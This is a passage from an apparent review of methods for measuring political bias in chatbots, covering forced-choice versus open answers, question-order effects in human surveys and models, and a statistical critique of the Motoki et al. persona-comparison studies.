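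The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B how far they agreed with 105 statements about American politics. They also trained a liberal and a conservative version of each model. All six models answered in free text, and another language model sorted each answer into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The original GPT-3.5 avoided a stance in 92.55% of its answers and the original Llama in 55.02%. The four liberal and conservative versions each did so in between 0.4% and 12.6% of theirs.

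Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed. That is reasonable if bias means how often a model takes sides in front of a user, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 has no lean when it does take a side. Setting aside 92.55% of replies left only about eight of the 105 statements in each round for estimating its position, and these may not have been typical. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and its left–right scale depends on the versions they trained themselves. The two-stage method is more useful than this result because it distinguishes a model that rarely takes a stance from one that takes moderate stances.

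### Writing first and choosing afterwards

Debevc and colleagues also ran an English-language test in which the models wrote a response before choosing an option. The chosen option matched the stance stated at the end of the response in 95.0% of cases where both were clear, but the rate was only 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model.

Compared with choosing directly, writing first moved scores 0.65 points left on the economic axis and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction on the social axis. When Qwen models also reasoned step by step before answering, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions. But the uncertainty intervals for writing without step-by-step reasoning included zero, and only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the two procedures, which is too few to show how far writing first moves a score. Röttger and colleagues found a shift in the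 opposite direction on the economic axis for open writing.

The effect of reasoning is better supported because it rests on many more matched Qwen runs. With reasoning on, scores averaged 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, and the scatter between prompt configurations shrank by about 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic one. Runs with and without reasoning also differed in settings such as temperature, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The average also moved, so the smaller scatter doesn't mean the new position is more accurate.

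### Why OpenAI tests open answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass Test (PCT) cover only a small part of everyday use and miss how bias can appear in realistic conversations. If a user asks why housing is expensive, the chatbot's several-paragraph answer may be slanted by what it leaves out, even if the chatbot never states an opinion.

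OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 meant very biased. It checked for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that dismissed the user's view or amplified the user's slant, and refusals without a valid reason.

The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare. Bias was greatest on charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

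This evaluation is closer to normal use, but it can't replace a measure of lean. The overall score measures how much bias the grader found, not whether that bias favoured the left or the right. It also depends on OpenAI's definition of objectivity and on an OpenAI model's judgement of other OpenAI models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Wachter and colleagues treat avoiding a political question as restraint, while OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias.

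### The case for forcing a choice

Multiple-choice tests are practical because every model gets the same options and nobody has to interpret a long, qualified essay. Rupprecht and colleagues found that without an instruction to choose, models so rarely returned a valid option that statistical analysis was impossible. With the instruction, 96% of replies were usable. They recommend forced choice for this reason, along with open questions where those make sense.

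Forcing a choice can also reveal a preference that doesn't show up in a balanced answer. A chatbot that lists arguments for and against a wealth tax may still favour one side when it has to rank policies or summarise a debate in one sentence. In the replication of the *Washington Post* test described earlier, most of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned slightly left after one-sided answers had become uncommon. Many users demand a decision from a chatbot, and forced answers are relevant to those tasks.

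Röttger and colleagues object that a choice made only under pressure is weak evidence of a view the model holds anyway. This objection is strongest when the model would almost never choose an option unless forced to. GPT-3.5's forced score describes a situation that its users in early 2024 would seldom have met. For a model that readily takes sides, the forced score is closer to its ordinary behaviour. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the study also reports how often each model takes a side when the prompt doesn't require it.

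## Do earlier questions change later answers?

In 1948 the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked people whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to gather news, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. People were more willing to admit Communist reporters if they had just answered the question about American ones.

Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment. Counts in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* show that 57% of people would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and 76% when it came second. Support for letting American reporters into a Communist country went the other way, from 83% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. (The column headings in Smith's table conflict with the text, and these figures follow the text.)

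The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that American reporters should be free to work in Russia find it awkward to refuse Russian reporters the same right, and those who have just refused to admit Communist reporters find it awkward to demand access for their own. The effect should therefore depend on how people answer the first question as well as which question comes first, and it did. Among people who would admit Communist reporters, at least 96% wanted access for American reporters in either order. Among those who would not, 40% wanted it when the American question came first, but only 22% when it came second. This comparison is a little rough because the order also changed how many people fell into each group.

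Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) describes the same norm affecting answers about a proposal for a compulsory year of national service. 43.4% of people strongly favoured service for young men when that question came first, but only 33.1% did when it followed the same question about young women. The drop came mostly or entirely from people who opposed national service for women.

### Assimilation and contrast

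In September 1997 Gallup asked half of a national sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

| | Said Clinton was honest | Said Gore was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% |
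| Gore first | 57% | 68% |

This is assimilation, in which the later answer moves towards the earlier one. Gore did worse when the question about him followed the one about Clinton, and Clinton did better when his followed Gore's, so the gap between them was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, both shifts are a little more than twice their standard error.

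In contrast effects, the later answer moves away from the earlier one. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a woman should be able to have an abortion if she wanted no more children. About 61% said yes when this question came first, but only 48% did when it followed a question about abortion when the child would probably have a birth defect, which most people accepted. Schuman and Presser suggested that people mentally subtracted birth defects from the broader question. But Smith points out that support also fell by 13 points among people who opposed abortion for birth defects, who had nothing to subtract. Perhaps wanting no more children seemed a weaker reason next to a birth defect, or the first question made it clear that the second excluded special circumstances.

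Earlier questions can shift different people's answers in opposite directions. In the General Social Survey, some people heard six statements about feeling powerless or ignored before they rated their confidence in major companies. Among people who agreed with three of the six, 10% of those who heard the statements first had a great deal of confidence, compared with 33% of those who rated the companies first. Among people who agreed with none, the figures were 52% and 40%. These shifts partly cancel out in an overall average.

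Large effects like these are unusual. Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions whose context happened to vary in a Detroit survey, and judged that about three showed real order effects. Smith found about six such effects among 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey. The resulting rate of roughly one question in 40 to 60 is probably an underestimate, because both surveys kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed order, and related questions are the most likely to affect one another. Placing unrelated questions between them usually weakens the effect. In a political questionnaire, order effects are therefore most likely between neighbouring questions on the same subject.

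### New session, single prompt or running conversation

Whether a chatbot can show such effects depends on how the researcher delivers the questions. The table lists the text that can influence the answer to the fifth question under three common set-ups.

| Set-up | Text that precedes the fifth answer | Possible question-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| New session for each question | The fifth question | None |
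| All questions in one prompt | Every question, and the model's first four answers | From the other questions and from earlier answers |
| Running conversation | The first five questions, and the model's first four answers | From earlier questions and from earlier answers |

Asking each question in a new session rules out question-order effects because the model's input contains nothing from the other questions. This works only if the software carries no memory between sessions, so researchers usually use a developer interface instead of a consumer app. Separate sessions don't remove the effects of wording and answer options.

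When all the questions are in one prompt, the model receives the whole list before it answers, so even its first answer can depend on the last question. A person with a paper questionnaire can also look ahead. Asking the questions one at a time in a single conversation is closer to a telephone interview, in which the respondent doesn't know the next question. But unlike a person, the model still has the exact wording of every earlier question.

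A model that has just written "agree" six times may also become more likely to write "agree" again because it is continuing the pattern in the text. If "agree" counts toward the same political side on every item, this would look like assimilation, even though the items' political content did not cause it.

Researchers can separate the effect of an earlier question from the effect of its answer. Kang asked a model the first question, then made two copies of the conversation, one with each possible answer written in as the model's own. Kang then asked the second question in both copies. If the second answer is the same in both copies but differs from the answer in a new session, the first question alone changed it. If the second answer differs between the copies, the first answer affected it too. Interviewers can't do this with people because they can't set a person's first answer.

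### What tests on models have found

An early study varied the order of whole tests. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave two March 2023 models the PCT and a 50-item personality test, one after the other, in 100 runs for each order. They then checked whether runs with higher scores for openness or agreeableness also had more left-wing or libertarian scores, as studies of people would suggest. A negative correlation means that they did. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

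| Personality trait and PCT axis | Personality test first | PCT first |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, economic | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Openness, social | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness, economic | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness, social | −0.40 | −0.17 |

Weber and colleagues concluded that the model carried context from the first test into the second. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlations were significant in only one order, which doesn't show that the two orders differ. In a standard comparison of correlations, none of the four differences is significant at the 5% level. The correlations also don't show whether the political score changed. GPT-4's correlations were weak in both orders, perhaps partly because its answers varied little. Its openness score had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points across 100 runs, compared with 8.31 for GPT-3.5.

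Sandhan and colleagues (2025) gave models personality tests without clearing the earlier conversation. Kang cites their finding that sensitivity to question order varied by model, so a result for one chatbot may not apply to another.

More recent work makes use of the influence of earlier answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, used four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1, to predict how real people had answered four large social surveys. The model received a description of the person and a few of their known answers. Instead of giving each prediction its own prompt, as is usual, Li and colleagues grouped related questions into one prompt and put those that seemed easiest first, so that a prediction about the importance of religion, for example, could inform a later one about same-sex marriage.

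Grouping the questions raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of known answers. With one known answer per question, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 50.6% to 54.3%. Putting the questions in random order lowered accuracy, and grouping them at random lowered it more.

These results suggest that earlier questions and answers affect later ones, but they don't isolate the effect. When questions were grouped, the model could also draw on the known answers chosen for the other questions, and the random-order test shuffled those known answers along with the questions. The experiment also measured how accurately a model imitated particular people, not the model's own political lean.

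What helps with prediction can be a problem for measurement. Suppose each of $n$ answers has variance $\sigma^2$ from run to run, and any two answers in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

If the 62 answers are independent, the correlation $\rho$ between them is zero and most of the random variation averages out. If each answer pulls the later ones slightly in its own direction, so that $\rho$ is 0.1, the variance of the overall score is about seven times as large and its standard deviation about 2.7 times as large. One early answer that happens to be right-wing can then make many of the later answers more right-wing. If each run was a single conversation, this could help explain why Grok 4.5 gave consistently pro-market answers in about half of its runs on the PCT and left-wing ones in the rest.

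Carryover can also make a questionnaire look more trustworthy than it is. When a model answers the items in a single conversation, its answers may be consistent only because the input includes its earlier answers.

### A regularity in people's order effects

Order effects in people have a surprising regularity, which gives researchers a more exact test of whether a model's effects resemble human ones. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B. The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") states that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders. In symbols,

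$$q=\big[p_{AB}(\text{yes, no})+p_{AB}(\text{no, yes})\big]-\big[p_{BA}(\text{yes, no})+p_{BA}(\text{no, yes})\big]=0$$

where $p_{AB}(\text{yes, no})$ is the probability of answering "yes" to A and then "no" to B, and $p_{BA}$ is the corresponding probability when B comes first.

In the Gallup poll, the share who called one man honest but not the other was 0.221 with Clinton first and 0.225 with Gore first, so $q$ is −0.004. Each man's own rating still moved by 7 or 8 points, because the order mainly changed how many people called both men honest or neither. With Gore first, the share who called both honest was roughly 7 points higher, and the share who called neither honest was lower by about the same amount.

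The equality comes from a model by Wang and Busemeyer (2013) that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which measuring one thing can change the result of measuring another. The model doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. Wang, a psychologist, told Inside Science that people form opinions on complex issues according to the immediate situation. The model predicts $q=0$ without adjustable numbers, and Wang and colleagues later found that this held closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

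Satisfying the equality doesn't show that the quantum model is right. Kang proves that simple repetition produces it too. Let $u$ and $v$ be the chances of a "yes" to A and to B when each comes first. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. The chance of two different answers is then

$$(1-r)\big[u(1-v)+(1-u)v\big]$$

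in either order, because swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the expression unchanged. With $u=0.5$, $v=0.7$ and $r=0.4$, it is 0.30 both ways, yet support for B falls from 70% when it comes first to 62% when it comes second. In people, repetition is a poor explanation. It predicts larger order effects when the two questions differ more in popularity, and across the human datasets the correlation was only 0.04. For a language model, which may well repeat its last answer, it is harder to dismiss.

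### Why an audit of Qwen could not identify the mechanism

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, including the Clinton and Gore questions. Three more were old pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the published results. The other five were new. Kang asked each pair in both orders within a running conversation and recorded the model's probability for each answer. For the 13 pairs with options labelled A and B, Kang also swapped the letters and averaged the results of the two versions.

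If any $q$ within 0.02 of zero counts as a match, five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. But the answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs, meaning that the model gave one option a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Kang then told the model to answer as an average adult American survey respondent in the year of the original poll. Seven of the eight pairs with a known year were still nearly deterministic.

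With answers like these, the test can't distinguish between explanations. For one pair, in one order, the model answered "yes" to both questions 39% of the time and "no" to both otherwise. In the other order, it always answered "no" to both. The two answers never differed, so the equality held perfectly despite a large order effect. That result would fit the quantum model, simple repetition, or a few fixed answers that flip with the context.

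The letters assigned to the answers also affected the results. On the Clinton and Gore questions, $q$ was −0.56 when A stood for "yes" and +0.92 when A stood for "no", so the average of +0.18 describes neither version. For four pairs, swapping the letters changed the result from a violation to a match.

The logistic curve introduced earlier helps explain why some pairs seemed unaffected by order while others reversed completely. If a model has a 99% chance of saying "yes", an earlier question that lowers the log-odds by 2 reduces that chance only to 93%, while one that lowers them by 6 reduces it to 20%. An earlier question may therefore change the log-odds considerably even when the percentage changes little.

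A study by Wilson and coauthors found that people were less likely to support affirmative action programmes for women after a question about programmes for racial minorities, according to The Journalist's Resource. Kang's pair of questions on the same two subjects showed almost no order effect in Qwen. The earlier question might not affect the model, or the model's answer might be too one-sided for the effect to show.

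Part of the difficulty is that a poll percentage combines the answers of many people, most of whom would give a definite answer. Sampling one model a thousand times doesn't produce a population of respondents. Telling the model to answer as the average respondent may make this worse, since it could reasonably give the majority answer every time. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agreed with a statement, a model answering as the average Republican could always agree and one answering as the average Democrat could always disagree, making the gap 100 points instead of 20.

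Kang's results come from one model with about four billion parameters, which had to answer with a single token and no written reasoning, so larger chatbots may behave differently. Kang recommends checking how spread out a model's answers are before treating its probabilities as survey percentages. Averaging over several models or personas could increase the spread, but violations in opposite directions might then cancel out, so the separate results need reporting too.

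### What randomising the order does

Pollsters often give each respondent the questions in a random order. In a 2013 survey about cutting the US budget deficit, the Pew Research Center found that answers depended on whether people heard a question first, second or third. Because the order was random, Pew could check that protecting Social Security and Medicare still ranked higher with the public in every position. But random order didn't make the survey comparable with an earlier one. Pew left out the trend on that question because its context had changed since March.

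Randomising stops any one order from determining the result, and it lets the researcher measure the effect of order. It doesn't remove that effect from the individual answers. Let $a$ be the answer an item would get without context, and $c_o$ the change that order $o$ causes. The average over $m$ equally common orders is

$$a+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{o}c_o$$

which equals $a$ only if the changes happen to cancel out. In the Gallup poll they didn't. Averaging the two orders gives Clinton 53.5% and Gore 64%, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap was 18 points when each man came first, which is the closest the poll came to an answer without context.

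The longer the questionnaire, the further the average over random orders moves from the answer a model gives when a question comes first. Each of two questions comes first in half of the orders, but each of the PCT's 62 items comes first in only 1.6%, so nearly every answer in a running conversation follows other political statements. If those statements generally make a model more libertarian, shuffling them will not remove that effect. The average would then describe how the model answers in the middle of a political questionnaire, which may differ from how it answers a user who raises one issue.

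Results from a handful of random orders also depend a good deal on which orders were drawn, since 62 items have about $3\times10^{85}$ possible orders. If all the questions share one prompt, shuffling changes their positions, but every answer still comes after the full list. If each question is asked in a new session, shuffling has no effect, because the model never receives more than one item per session. The same applies to the order in which a study asks about personas within one conversation.

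A researcher who wants answers unaffected by other questions has to ask each item in a new session. Comparing these answers with those the model gives to the same items in randomly ordered conversations shows how much the rest of the questionnaire changes them. New sessions can be a worse choice when the model is being compared with people who took the whole questionnaire in a fixed order. Those people's answers include any effect of the order, and a model that gets each item alone is answering under different conditions. Giving the model the same order makes the conditions more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that the order affects the model and the people in the same way.

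## What does comparing default answers with a persona's answers control for?

Researchers who ask a chatbot the same questions with and without a persona hope that the questionnaire's distortions will cancel out. How fully they cancel depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The most modest conclusion is that the personas differ, meaning that the model answers differently as a Democrat than as a Republican. A stronger conclusion is that the default answers are closer to one persona's answers than to the other's, which is usually what people mean when they call a model biased. Whether a persona resembles real partisans is a separate question.

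A model could play two partisan personas as caricatures that differ greatly from each other and from any actual voter. Its default answers might then be closer to those of the Democratic caricature without resembling the views of people who vote Democratic.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose a model answers one item as persona $p$, and the question comes in form $f$, meaning a particular wording, set of options and order. The answer can be written as

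$$y_{pf}=\mu+a_p+b_f+c_{pf}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average for the item, $a_p$ is the persona effect, and $b_f$ is the question-form effect, a push that every persona receives equally. The last term, $c_{pf}$, is the interaction, the extra push that this form gives to this persona only. Subtracting the Democrat's answer from the Republican's gives

$$y_{Rf}-y_{Df}=(a_R-a_D)+(c_{Rf}-c_{Df})$$

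Comparing default answers with a persona's answers removes the question-form effect but not the interaction. The table shows both cases for "The rich are too highly taxed", using made-up answers scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree").

| Form of the question | Democrat | Republican | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Pushes both personas up by 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
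| Pushes the Democrat up by 0.4 and the Republican down by 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The same question wording or format can easily shift one persona's answers more than another's. A persona that already answers 2.9 has almost no room to move up, so a push towards agreement affects it less than one that answers 1.5. A loaded word such as "welfare" may also draw a more negative response from a Republican persona than from a Democratic one.

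A feature of the prompt can also affect the default answers differently from the personas' answers. Suppose the default answer to the plain question is 1.3, which is 0.5 from the Democrat's answer and 0.7 from the Republican's. If the feature raises only the default answer by 0.3, to 1.6, the default is now nearer the Republican's answer, although neither persona's answer has moved. Such a shift is plausible, since Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models adapt their default answers to the kind of person who hands out questionnaires, and a model told to be a Republican may do so less.

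### The best-known comparison

Much of the public argument about ChatGPT's politics goes back to a study by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), *More human than human*. They had the model answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (PCT) as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and scored the answers from 0 to 3. They repeated this 100 times, randomizing the order of the statements each time.

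To get one figure per statement, they used bootstrapping. From the 100 answers to a statement, a program draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and takes the average. It does this 1,000 times. Motoki and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the 62 pairs of averages:

$$\text{Default}_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Persona}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

With a single persona in the equation, the standardised version of $\beta_1$ is the correlation between the two sets of averages. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly from statement to statement.

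| Persona | Slope $\beta_1$ | Constant $\beta_0$ | Standardised slope (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | 1.679 | −0.118 |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.859 |

The result for the average Republican did not differ significantly from zero. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic bias towards the Democrats. The constant is the default answer that the line predicts where the persona's average is 0, so it goes up almost automatically when the slope turns negative. Motoki and colleagues mistakenly read it as the average disagreement between the default answers and the persona's.

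Motoki and colleagues argued that the PCT's quality as a test hardly matters here, because each question is "a control for itself". That is only partly true when the comparison is a correlation. A uniform push towards agreement raises every average equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. But if the phrasing of some statements attracts agreement from every persona, the default answers will correlate more with both personas' answers. For example, if two sets of answers are unrelated, adding a shared push that varies across statements as much as each set does raises their correlation from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting one set of answers from the other would remove that push.

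Opinions that both parties share have the same effect. A model that held only those opinions would correlate with both personas, although Motoki and colleagues expected an unbiased model to correlate with neither. The gap between the correlations of 0.957 and −0.118 is therefore more informative than 0.957 alone.

The study also placed each round on the compass. With the weights it used, answering "strongly disagree" to every PCT item gives −4.36 on the social axis, so the test's unbalanced keying makes a chatbot that always disagrees look libertarian rather than authoritarian.

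### The radical, placebo and profession checks

The party labels clearly affected the answers. The radical personas were a dose-response test, since a stronger political instruction should have a stronger effect. It did on the Republican side, where the correlation fell from −0.118 to −0.859. On the Democratic side the correlation hardly changed, but the slope fell because the radical's answers were more extreme than the default ones. The answers to single items mostly make sense too. On whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt, the default answer averaged 1.95, the average Democrat's 2.29, the average Republican's 1.16 and the radical Republican's 0.77.

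Other averages are odd. The average Republican agreed more than the average Democrat (2.41 against 2.01) that economic globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations, while the radical Republican scored 0.81. On "The rich are too highly taxed", the average Democrat scored 1.50 and the average Republican 1.06, the reverse of the expected order. If the Republican persona's answers were muddled, their correlation with the default answers would be low whatever the model's own lean.

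For the placebo test, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write politically neutral questions and put them to the same personas. This time, both personas' answers correlated strongly with the default ones. This is a fair check on whether the words "Democrat" and "Republican" are enough to create a gap on any subject. It cannot detect a distortion that appears only where the parties disagree, and many of the statements were uncontroversial, such as that people would rather live in a clean environment than in a polluted one.

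The pattern also appeared in Brazil and the United Kingdom. The chatbot's default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with its answers as a Lula supporter and 0.98 with its answers as a Labour supporter. In both countries, the default answers correlated more negatively with the right-wing persona's answers than they did with the average Republican persona's.

In the last check, the model answered as people in various professions. Its answers as a journalist had a correlation of 0.94 with the Democrat persona's. That surprised the researchers, since more American journalists call themselves "middle of the road" (43.8%) than left-leaning (38.8%). The model's answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to the Republican persona's, and its answers as a member of the military were closer to the Democrat persona's, although both groups lean Republican in reality.

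Motoki and colleagues counted these mismatches as further evidence of a Democratic bias. They may be, but they also undermine the method. A model that imitates soldiers badly may also imitate Republicans badly, in which case the distance between its default answers and its "Republican" answers is a poor measure of its distance from real Republicans.

### One line, three answers

In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first objected that the 2023 study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rather than ChatGPT. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and the GPT-3.5 version on 33. When required to pick an option, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time, whereas the model in the 2023 study never refused.

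The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Motoki and colleagues put all the statements into one prompt and asked for one line of output per statement. Each line had to contain the statement, the model's own choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, in that order, so the model always answered for itself first. Shuffling the statements changed which line each one appeared on, but the order within each line stayed the same in all 100 rounds.

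Colin Fraser reran the prompt on ChatGPT itself, reproduced the general result, and then swapped the order of the parties. He posted the results on Twitter, and the blog post *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes them. ChatGPT agreed more often with the Democrat when "Democrat" came first in the prompt, and more often with the Republican when "Republican" came first. Overall, it agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time.

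Fraser also found signs that the length of the prompt made the model less likely to follow the instruction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the model seemed after a while to stop doing the task and answer every question the same way. *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* quotes Narayanan on four flaws, each of which he considered fatal on its own: the older model, the prompt that got round refusals, the order of the parties, and the length of the prompt.

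The 81% is hard to interpret without a matching figure for the party that came second, because on some statements all three answers will be the same. A Twitter thread is also harder to check than a paper with published data. But the reversal doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If swapping two words changes which party the model agrees with, the original order must account for much of the original result.

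### How copying produces a high correlation

Suppose a model has no preference between the parties. Its own average answers to four statements are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If it didn't copy these answers, it would answer 2, 1, 2, 1 as a Democrat and 1, 2, 1, 2 as a Republican, so its own answers would have zero correlation with both. Now suppose that in 80% of rounds, the model copies the answer it has just written for itself when it answers for the party named first.

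| Statement | Model's own answer | Democrat, no copying | Republican, no copying | Democrat named first | Republican named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Correlation with own answer | | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Whichever party comes first appears to share the model's politics almost perfectly, and the other party, if its answers are not copied, stays at zero. In general, if the two sets of answers are unrelated and equally spread out, copying a share $c$ of them produces a correlation of

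$$r=\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c)^2}}$$

A share of about 77% is enough to produce the published 0.957.

Randomizing the item order doesn't prevent copying, because the party's answer still comes after the model's own on every line. It can only spread the effect of a fading instruction more evenly over the statements. Bootstrapping doesn't help either, because it resamples the same 100 rounds, including the copied answers. Comparing each statement with itself also fails, because copying affects one persona and not the other, which changes the gap between them. In the example, the true gap between the parties on the second statement is 1 point, but it shrinks to 0.2 when the Democrat is named first.

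The published averages show that the model did not just repeat its default answers word for word when it answered as a Democrat. On the statement that what consenting adults do in a private bedroom is no business of the state, the default answer was "agree" in 98 of the 100 rounds. The Democrat's answers averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.744. On a scale from 0 to 3, with at least one answer of 0, those figures require that 52 to 64 of the 100 answers differed from "agree". About half of the 100 were "strongly agree", and between 86 and 94 were on the same side as the default.

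This pattern would appear if the model exaggerated its own answer, or if it had a good idea of what Democrats think and mildly agreed with them. The original data can't separate the two explanations because the researchers used only one sequence, which is why Fraser's swap was informative.

### Which conclusions survive the reversal?

The reversal most weakens the study's main finding, that the default answers are closer to the Democrat persona's. In Fraser's test, that finding held with the parties in one order but not the other. The swap doesn't show which answers changed. The model processed the whole instruction before answering, so the order could have affected its default answers, the personas' answers or both.

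The evidence that the personas differ from one another is stronger, though the size of the difference is doubtful. Copying alone cannot turn a correlation of zero into the radical Republican's −0.859. A habit of making the last answer on each line the opposite of the first could produce it, but then the direction of each answer would depend on the default answer and not on what radical Republicans believe. The radical Republican agreed that abortion should always be illegal when the woman's life is not in danger (2.09) and disagreed that same-sex couples should be able to adopt. Both answers fit the label, but they are also the opposite of the default answers. Reversing the order of the radical personas would help separate these explanations.

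The 2023 study included no real partisans, so it could not show whether the persona's answers resembled theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for asking the model how Democrats and Republicans would answer instead of using survey data from people, as an earlier paper had. Their objection would apply even if the order of the parties made no difference.

None of this shows that ChatGPT was neutral in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may express liberal views, but say this study provides little evidence of it. The Brookings test described earlier provided better evidence, because several of the consistent answers were left-leaning and the order of the opposed assertions made no difference. A later study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory to give it a user's political opinions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects.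 Without that information, ChatGPT's answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. This compares users rather than roles the model plays, but it avoids having the Democrat's answer follow the model's own on the same line.

Researchers still cite the 2023 correlations. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) calls the findings compelling, although it compares ChatGPT with real people instead of personas. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) summarises the study by its correlations of 0.96 and −0.12.

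### What the 2025 study changed

Two years after their earlier study, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested GPT-4 on Pew's political typology quiz in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. Each prompt now contained a single role, either an average American, an average left-wing American or an average right-wing American. The model no longer wrote one persona's answer straight after another's, so the effect Fraser found could not arise in the same way. Each prompt still contained all the questions, in random order.

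Motoki and colleagues also used survey answers from real partisans instead of the model's impersonations of them. Pew had asked its respondents to rate Joe Biden and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. The researchers counted people as left-wing if they gave Biden at least 70 and Trump at most 15, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. They then compared each group's answers to 19 questions with GPT-4's answers as an average American and with those of the whole Pew sample.

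When GPT-4 answered as an average American, the slope of its answers on those of left-wing Americans was 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the real average American. For right-wing Americans' answers, neither slope was clearly different from zero. Motoki and colleagues conclude that the American public is closer to the left on these questions, but that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

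This is a better test of whether a persona resembles real people, but its result is weaker than the two slopes suggest. The gap of 0.305 between them is about 1.7 times its standard error. That figure is approximate because it treats the two estimates as independent, although they share the same 19 questions. The slopes also measure something different from the 2023 correlations. The published fit statistics imply that GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.73 with those of left-wing Americans, while the real public's answers correlated at 0.80. Judged by correlation, as in the first study, GPT-4 would be slightly less aligned with the left than Americans are.

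The slope is steeper because GPT-4's averages varied about 1.8 times as much from question to question as the public's. This wider variation may have little to do with politics. Suppose the public is divided equally between left and right. On one question, 90% of the left and 40% of the right agree, which makes 65% overall. On another, 20% of the left and 60% of the right agree, which makes 40%. Regressing the public's answers on the left's gives a slope of 25/70, or 0.36. A model that plays the average American by always giving the majority answer scores 100% and 0%, so its slope is 100/70, or 1.43. Measured by slope, the model appears four times as left-wing as the public, even though it gave the public's majority answer to both questions.

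Motoki and colleagues say they addressed a different problem, which was whether repeated answers settle on a stable average. The average settled after about 100 rounds, and the team collected 200 to be safe. But the order effect in the 2023 prompt would have been just as stable, so averaging over more rounds would not have removed it.

The study also dropped the default condition. An "average American" is itself a persona, and the prompt told GPT-4 that its responses would not count as its own opinions. The questionnaire part therefore can't show whether GPT-4's default answers lie nearer the left. The study tested this more directly with free text. GPT-4 wrote 20 short opinion essays, each requested separately, on each of 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and another language model compared their meaning. The general essays were more similar to the left-wing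 ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, with two ties.

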